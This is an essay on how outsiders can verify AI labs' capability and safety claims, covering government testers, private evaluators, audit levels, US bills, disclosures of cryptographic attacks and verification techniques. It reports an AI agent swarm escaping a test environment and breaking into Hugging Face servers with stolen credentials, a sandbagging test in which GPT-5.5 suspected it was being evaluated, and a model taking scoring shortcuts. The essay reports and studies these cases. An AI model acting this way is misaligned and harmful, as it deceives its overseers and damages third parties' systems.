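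By October the administration had renamed the US AI testing agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

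Some related work still reaches the public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark in October, made in partnership with the center. But a benchmark does not show how a particular model performed. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai said its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. CAISI was well placed to check that claim because it had tested the previous version against Anthropic's models only a month earlier.

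### When will outsiders believe a state tester?

A government tester's findings are easiest to trust when the model has open weights and the test is public. CAISI doesn't need the developer's help to run DeepSeek V4, and a skeptical government can download the same model and repeat the test. But that government can't repeat the tests CAISI ran on American models with their safeguards off, so it has to trust CAISI for that part of the comparison.

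A state may be the only tester with enough access to answer some questions. To find out whether an unreleased model could help someone break into a military network, a tester needs the model with its safeguards off and secret knowledge of how such networks fail. Other agencies of the same government can examine the evidence, but everyone else has to trust the conclusion, as with DARPA's confidential review of Microsoft's quantum computer.

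That trust will be weakest when the government has its own dispute with a developer. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department has been fighting in court since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, forced Anthropic's models off the market. If the government now held back an Anthropic model and cleared a similar one from OpenAI, the reason might be that Anthropic's model was more dangerous. But without published criteria or results, nobody outside the government could tell whether the decision was based on the tests or the dispute.

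## Can private evaluators and auditors be independent enough?

Private evaluators don't enforce export controls or compete with a foreign power, so they avoid the main conflict of interest that government testers face. But they need funding and access to models, and both often come from the companies they are evaluating. For example, OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath questions that Epoch AI later used to test OpenAI's models.

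### Five evaluators compared

METR, Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation are nonprofits, and Artificial Analysis is a company. MLCommons is a consortium of technology companies, best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast hardware can train and run AI models.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it tests | Who can stop publication | A check it has made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Public models and some unreleased ones | OpenAI, for work on its unreleased models | Cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to 6 after finding that the model had used shortcuts |
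| Epoch AI | Mostly donors, with some commissioned work | Mainly public models | Nobody, for public models | Scored o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath, against OpenAI's 25.2% |
| ARC Prize | Donors | Models run on puzzles it has not published | Nobody, for public models | Scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's |
| Artificial Analysis | Customers, including AI companies | Mainly public models | Nobody, for public models | Ranked Kimi K3 third on its index, which supported much of Moonshot's claim |
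| MLCommons | Member companies | Hardware, which the companies test themselves | Companies can withdraw their own results before publication | Rival companies review each round of MLPerf results, but these are not claims about how capable a model is |

An evaluator can test a public model as any customer would, without asking the developer to approve the results. But the developer still runs the service. Brundage and colleagues list problems evaluators have met, including very low usage limits, updates halfway through a test, and providers that switched to a weaker version of a model without notice when their servers were busy. An evaluator may not be able to notice the switch.

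Early access lets an evaluator publish on launch day and see things that customers don't. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that high scores might block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered every question correctly on two versions of the test. But Apollo could also read the model's private reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its behavior was being tested. This makes the result less reassuring than the answers alone would suggest.

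METR has used early and confidential access to check a developer's reasoning as well as its models. It reviewed Anthropic's methods and evidence for a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In another analysis, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which outsiders could not have judged from the published version.

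ARC Prize is in a stronger position than most evaluators because it owns the test and keeps the scored puzzles secret. It decided to report a second score after OpenAI complained about the harness. OpenAI had a good technical argument, and readers can still see the standard score, though the decision could look like giving in to a powerful company.

MLPerf gets much of its credibility from requiring companies to submit the code behind their results and letting competitors object before publication. Everyone in its "closed" division must use essentially the same AI model and method, while the "open" division allows changes. Language model tests could have similar divisions, one where all developers use a shared harness and another where each uses its own.

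### What developers allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers may publish noncommercial research based on their work if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. The excerpts set no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. Anything an unreleased model produces counts as confidential, including the tester's own findings. One excerpt also makes the contract's terms confidential, so a tester bound by it would have needed permission to tell readers about the approval rule.

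OpenAI says it reviews outside evaluators' drafts to protect confidential information and check accuracy. It names three reports published after such a review, by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular. These reports show that OpenAI approves some publications, but they don't show how often it has refused, because a blocked report would probably stay secret.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That removes the most obvious pressure on testers, but even those who decline payment need OpenAI's cooperation to test its next model early. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can make evaluators reluctant to publish findings that might lose them future access.

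The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It distinguishes three jobs for outsiders: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by other methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. Developers choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply, and give them only the information they need. Developers have good security reasons to limit access to a model's weights, but an outsider who sees only what the developer considers necessary is unlikely to find a problem that the developer has overlooked or wants to hide.

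The report explicitly excludes general performance tests. Its examples concern dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it offers little guidance on how to check whether one company's model is better at coding than another's.

Evaluators have begun to set their own terms. METR and seven other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, the forum's first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and says they should choose their own methods. The standard is voluntary, so it helps most if evaluators refuse work that doesn't meet it.

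### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these private arrangements with audits. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 74% of a set of coding tasks. In their terminology, measuring how well the model codes is evaluation, and checking whether the 74% figure is true is verification. An audit can include both, but auditors also examine the company's records, systems and staff, and state how much confidence outsiders can have in the conclusions.

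They want auditors to look at the whole company because a sound finding about one model can mislead. The company might run a riskier model internally, or change the public model's filters a week after the audit. To show how far an auditor has ruled out such problems, they propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Length | What the auditor needs | What a reader could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
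|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Ordinary access to several versions of a model, with the option of turning filters off, and some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular danger | A gap between the company's documents and what it really does |
| AAL-2 | Months | A partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or deliberate concealment |
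| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to all models and training data, and the right to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware tests, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company is keeping to an agreement, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

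They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

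The two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they largely rely on the company's honesty. A clean AAL-1 report should therefore give only limited reassurance to a policymaker who already distrusts the developer. Three of the paper's authors worked for METR and one for Epoch AI, organizations that might do some of this work. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the paper openly discusses the weaknesses of current evaluations, including METR's own.

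Much depends on how many records the auditor checks. If a company has *N* recorded test results, *m* of them misreported, and an auditor checks *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one misreported result is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If a company reports 200 results and 10 are misreported, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10. Checking 50 raises the chance to about 95%. This assumes the company has handed over the full list. If it has left out its embarrassing runs, a random sample of the rest won't reveal them.

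### Auditing a claim to be better than a rival

The proposal is for claims about safety and security, which usually concern one company. To check a company's claim that its model is better than a rival's, an auditor would need comparable access to both companies, and the rival has no obligation to cooperate. If it refuses, the auditor can still test the rival's public model, but the rival may then object that the auditor used the wrong settings.

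Safety auditors mainly worry that a model is more dangerous than it appears, so they try to draw out its strongest performance. A company that claims to lead is instead tempted to make its model look better than it is. To check such a claim, an auditor would need to know every version the company tried, how many attempts each had, which results the company left out, and whether the rival's model had the same tools and budget. The company's safety culture and the security of its buildings would matter much less.

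Some AAL-2 methods would work well for checking capability claims. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the model being examined is the one the public receives, which would have exposed the special version of Llama 4 in the Arena. The auditor also reruns some of the company's tests and can detect selective reporting. But auditors get full access to training data only at AAL-3, so an AAL-2 auditor could not rule out contamination. Writing new test items, as ARC Prize does, takes much less work than searching all of a model's training data.

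A shared harness is harder to agree on. For comparisons between coding agents, OpenAI suggests an open-source one such as its own Codex CLI. Anyone can inspect the code, but Anthropic could reasonably object that OpenAI's models are likely to be better suited to OpenAI's software. OpenAI also mentions choosing several standard harnesses in advance, which a rival would find easier to accept.

For most claims of superiority, a fair test on new items could show what a full audit would, at lower cost. An audit becomes worthwhile when the evidence exists only inside a company, for example when it claims that its unreleased model is ahead.

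### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

About a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the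 firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain which policies they had broken or how.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR and gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

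The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can legitimately ask an evaluator to investigate and still punish an employee who passes on something outside the agreed limits. But OpenAI may have applied its rules more strictly because the conversations were inconvenient. To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need to see the messages and the rules that applied when the researchers sent them.

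The firings could make METR's work harder under either account. Investigators learn a lot from employees who explain which records exist and where the official description is incomplete. If employees can't tell which answers might get them fired, they will probably say less, even when the contract guarantees full access. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving staff and evaluators the same written list of what employees may discuss, and by having someone outside the management chain decide unclear cases.

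### Lessons from financial auditing

Companies have long paid the accountants who check their books. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen therefore risked losing large fees if it upset Enron, and it sometimes checked arrangements it had helped to design. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits.

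The following year, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors can do for companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Other common safeguards include waiting periods before an auditor can take a job with a client and limits on how much of a firm's income can come from one client. These reforms reduced some conflicts of interest, but clients still pay their auditors. The board's inspectors have repeatedly found careless work and too much box-checking. Financial audits also have a poor record of catching fraud, although much of the public assumes that is their purpose.

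The limit on income from one client would be difficult to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. In other fields the usual threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Suppose an auditor works for five frontier developers, each of which pays $1 million a year. Each then provides 20% of its income. To bring that down to 10%, the auditor would need an extra income of *x* million dollars from other work, where

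$$\frac{1}{5 + x} = 0.10, \quad \text{so } x = 5$$

A private evaluator or auditor would have to get half of its business from outside the frontier companies. A specialist evaluator might find that hard, while a large accounting firm could do it easily but would need to hire specialists.

Another remedy is to stop developers from paying their auditors directly. Brundage and colleagues mention that the money could instead come from insurers, an industry levy, or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers have an especially strong incentive to want accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The paper does not recommend a single option because little research exists on how well the alternatives work.

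Some encouraging evidence comes from another field. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors who measured factories' pollution were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

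### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make some of these checks compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out two levels of checking:

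| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Annual audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier of whether its safeguards are adequate |

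The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a developer pay its auditor, but the payment could not depend on the results, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. Licensed verifiers would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This would prevent a developer from withholding a bad report from officials, which it might be able to do under a private contract. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

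These protections are stronger than those evaluators have now, but developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market. Competition could improve the work, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier. The bill partly addresses this risk by requiring an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

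Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it doesn't fix technical standards in law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime". That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also had a subtitle on whistleblower protections. The summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention any, which looks like a significant gap after the dismissals at OpenAI.

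The bill would do little to settle which company has the best model. It prohibits knowingly false statements in the safety reports that developers must publish, but those reports don't have to compare a model with its rivals.

A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers could not choose a lenient private verifier, but everyone would depend on the government's competence and impartiality.

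LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

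## What if the model is secret or a decision is due within days?

An annual audit is little help to an official who has to decide this week. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on the mathematics behind the encryption that governments are now adopting. Two days later, US agencies urged a faster change of encryption, citing other discoveries that they did not describe. Outsiders could check the published attack but not the other discoveries.

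### What the published attack can reach

Governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes lattices as high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard without one. Both standards use structured lattices, built from blocks with a regular algebraic pattern that makes the systems efficient but also gives attackers something to exploit.

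Anthropic's attack exploits it with a quantum computer. If *n* is the size of each block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the running time is

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

The running time of earlier attacks grows much faster with *n*. For illustration, if an attack takes 2^*n* steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. Ignoring the constants hidden by the *O*, the new formula rises only from 2^64 to 2^81.

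CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of either standard. A reader who overlooked those constants might conclude that 2^64 steps would be enough, because the standards use blocks of size 256. Older attacks need vastly less computation than the new one, and even they are far beyond practical reach. Stronger versions of the standards also use more blocks rather than larger ones, so they do not grow in the way that favors the new attack.

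The attack therefore does not endanger data encrypted with structured lattices today, but it raises doubts about their future security. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in them.

### Two weeks for a panel

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers. Anthropic gave the results to several of them on November 16. The group announced itself on November 29, while rumors of a broken cipher were circulating online, according to Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. CIRG published its assessment the next day, so some members had the results for 14 days before publication.

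CIRG's listed members serve in a personal capacity. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had also reviewed OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Another member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design the systems behind both standards. He has a reason to want the standards to survive, but a panel without the people who know them best would have needed much longer. The group also urged NIST to standardize alternatives based on different mathematics, which people merely protecting their own designs would be unlikely to do.

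Anthropic's proofs came with Lean versions, so the panel could focus on what the theorem meant for real systems. The panel used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate its cost. It expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. It advised organizations in the meantime to continue the transition, choose the highest security level they can support, and consider combining systems based on different mathematics.

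Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits a day later, Ryan (2026) agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice cryptography. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

The panel had to take on trust one part of Anthropic's report, the statement that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. Anyone can check a published attack, but a failed search is reassuring only if the searchers tried hard. CIRG therefore asked AI labs to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

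In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature system. HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after publication. The two weeks before publication were essential to that quick withdrawal because, according to the security vendor newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic had given the attack to HAWK's designers in June.

### The discoveries that nobody published

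On December 2, the White House cyber office, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies had consulted those companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if, for example, only a rich government could afford the attack.

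Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Having two competitors vouch for the discoveries is mildly reassuring, but they did not say whether they had found the same weakness, so this may not be a replication.

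Outsiders tried to work out the rest. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) examines which algorithms the NSA told operators to replace. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thought RSA, an older system, might serve as a stopgap. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised assuming that RSA was affected too. Neither the agencies nor the labs have confirmed either view. NIST's expression of confidence doesn't settle the question, because it appears to cover only the published lattice work.

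Officials could still act sensibly without settling the matter. Old encryption has to be retired eventually because quantum computers will threaten it, and both CIRG and the agencies recommended the same replacement. The secret discoveries changed only how quickly to make the switch. Secrecy still made the switch harder, because an operator with some systems on RSA and others on elliptic curves did not know which to replace first. Soghoian also warns that a rushed migration can take important systems down.

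The next rapid review may be harder to arrange. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering whether to require security clearances for such work and to see significant findings first. At least five of CIRG's 21 members work at institutions outside the United States, and clearance rules could exclude some of them.

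### Reading an unreleased model's progress from a curve

A lab can also disclose a measurement without releasing the model. On November 22, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, including one it uses internally. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token. The loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

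Here *p_i* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed the data for METR. In a fit that excluded the internal model, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct token rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

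Outsiders can reproduce that analysis from the published numbers, but they can't check the numbers because OpenAI ran the tests itself on its own private code. Newer models might also have trained on similar code, which would make the test easier for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the data give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. That disadvantage makes the disclosure more credible, although OpenAI also stands to gain from appearing to accelerate.

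The curve does not show why progress sped up. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the speedup is catching up and may not last. Figures for the computing power behind each model would help test this explanation.

Loss also doesn't measure everything a finished model can do. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful work. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no break like the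 one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

Pachocki wants labs to use loss in setting shared limits on new models, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports the search for shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. A limit would also reverse the usual temptation, because a lab would want its model to look weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a lab could build a very capable model that avoids the letter Z. Suppose a model gives 1% of tokens a millionth of the probability they deserve. Its loss rises by

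$$0.01 \times \ln(10^6) \approx 0.14$$

which hides almost 11 months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, even if the model is just as useful.

The developer can instead let an evaluator see the private evidence. METR did this at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers also have to trust METR's choice among them.

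### Proving something without revealing it

Some secret methods can be tested by their results. If a lab says it can break a cipher, an outsider can make a new pair of keys, publish the public key and ask the lab for the private one. Anyone can check the answer almost instantly, and the lab reveals nothing about its method. This test doesn't work if the attack is an improvement but still takes too much computation to run, although the lab could then break a smaller example. A successful test would also reveal which cipher is weak, which the government may want to hide.

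A cryptographic hash can show that a result or test existed before a certain date. It works like this:

1. The owner puts the proof, prediction or test questions in a file and adds a long random number.
2. A standard program, such as SHA-256, turns the file into a fingerprint of 256 bits, and the owner publishes it.
3. After the event, the owner releases the file and anyone can recompute the fingerprint.

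Changing a single letter changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. The random number prevents outsiders from finding a short secret by testing guesses. Computing the fingerprint of an ordinary document takes a fraction of a second. In 2017, the programmer Peter Todd combined the fingerprints of about 750 million Internet Archive files and dated them all with one Bitcoin transaction. Proving that one of those files belongs to the set takes about 30 further fingerprints, less than a kilobyte of data.

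Buckmaster and Alpöge could have used a hash to prove that they had their result on fluid equations in August, before OpenAI began its own work. The hash would not have shown whether their work influenced OpenAI. A hash also does not show that a result is correct. A company could publish hashes of 20 predictions and reveal only the one that came true, so it should have to reveal every file it hashes.

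Secure hardware can run a private test on a private model, so that the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the weights:

1. Both sides inspect a small program that will run the test and release only the score.
2. A processor loads the program into a protected area of memory and signs a report identifying it.
3. Both sides check the report, then send the encrypted model and questions to that program.
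4. The program publishes the score with fingerprints of the model and the test.

This slows typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 processors by less than 7%, according to a 2024 benchmark by the company Phala. The nonprofit OpenMined tried the approach with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The pilot showed that the procedure works, but not that a frontier lab would accept it for its best model.

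The score is only as trustworthy as the hardware. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys that sign such reports. A developer has that access in its own data center, so a neutral party should host the test. Intel also signs its reports using a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about the secret discoveries, someone able to exploit them might forge a report without touching the machine. Even a genuine report cannot show that the developer submitted its strongest model, or the one it will sell.

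A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, without relying on special hardware:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. It runs the model and translates the whole calculation into equations.
3. It produces a short proof that the hidden weights match the fingerprint and satisfy the equations.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

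The main obstacle is the computing needed. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If each proof covers 2,000 tokens, a test with 500 tasks of 100,000 tokens each would require 25,000 proofs, or about 260 days at 15 minutes each. A lab could share the work among many processors, and newer proof systems may be faster, but a frontier model would probably be much larger.

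A proof of this kind would stop a company from passing off a person's work, or another model's, as its own model's output. But it would not show how many failed attempts the company discarded. Nor would it show who wrote the useful ideas in the prompt, so it could not settle how much credit a model deserves for a theorem unless the company also published the prompt.
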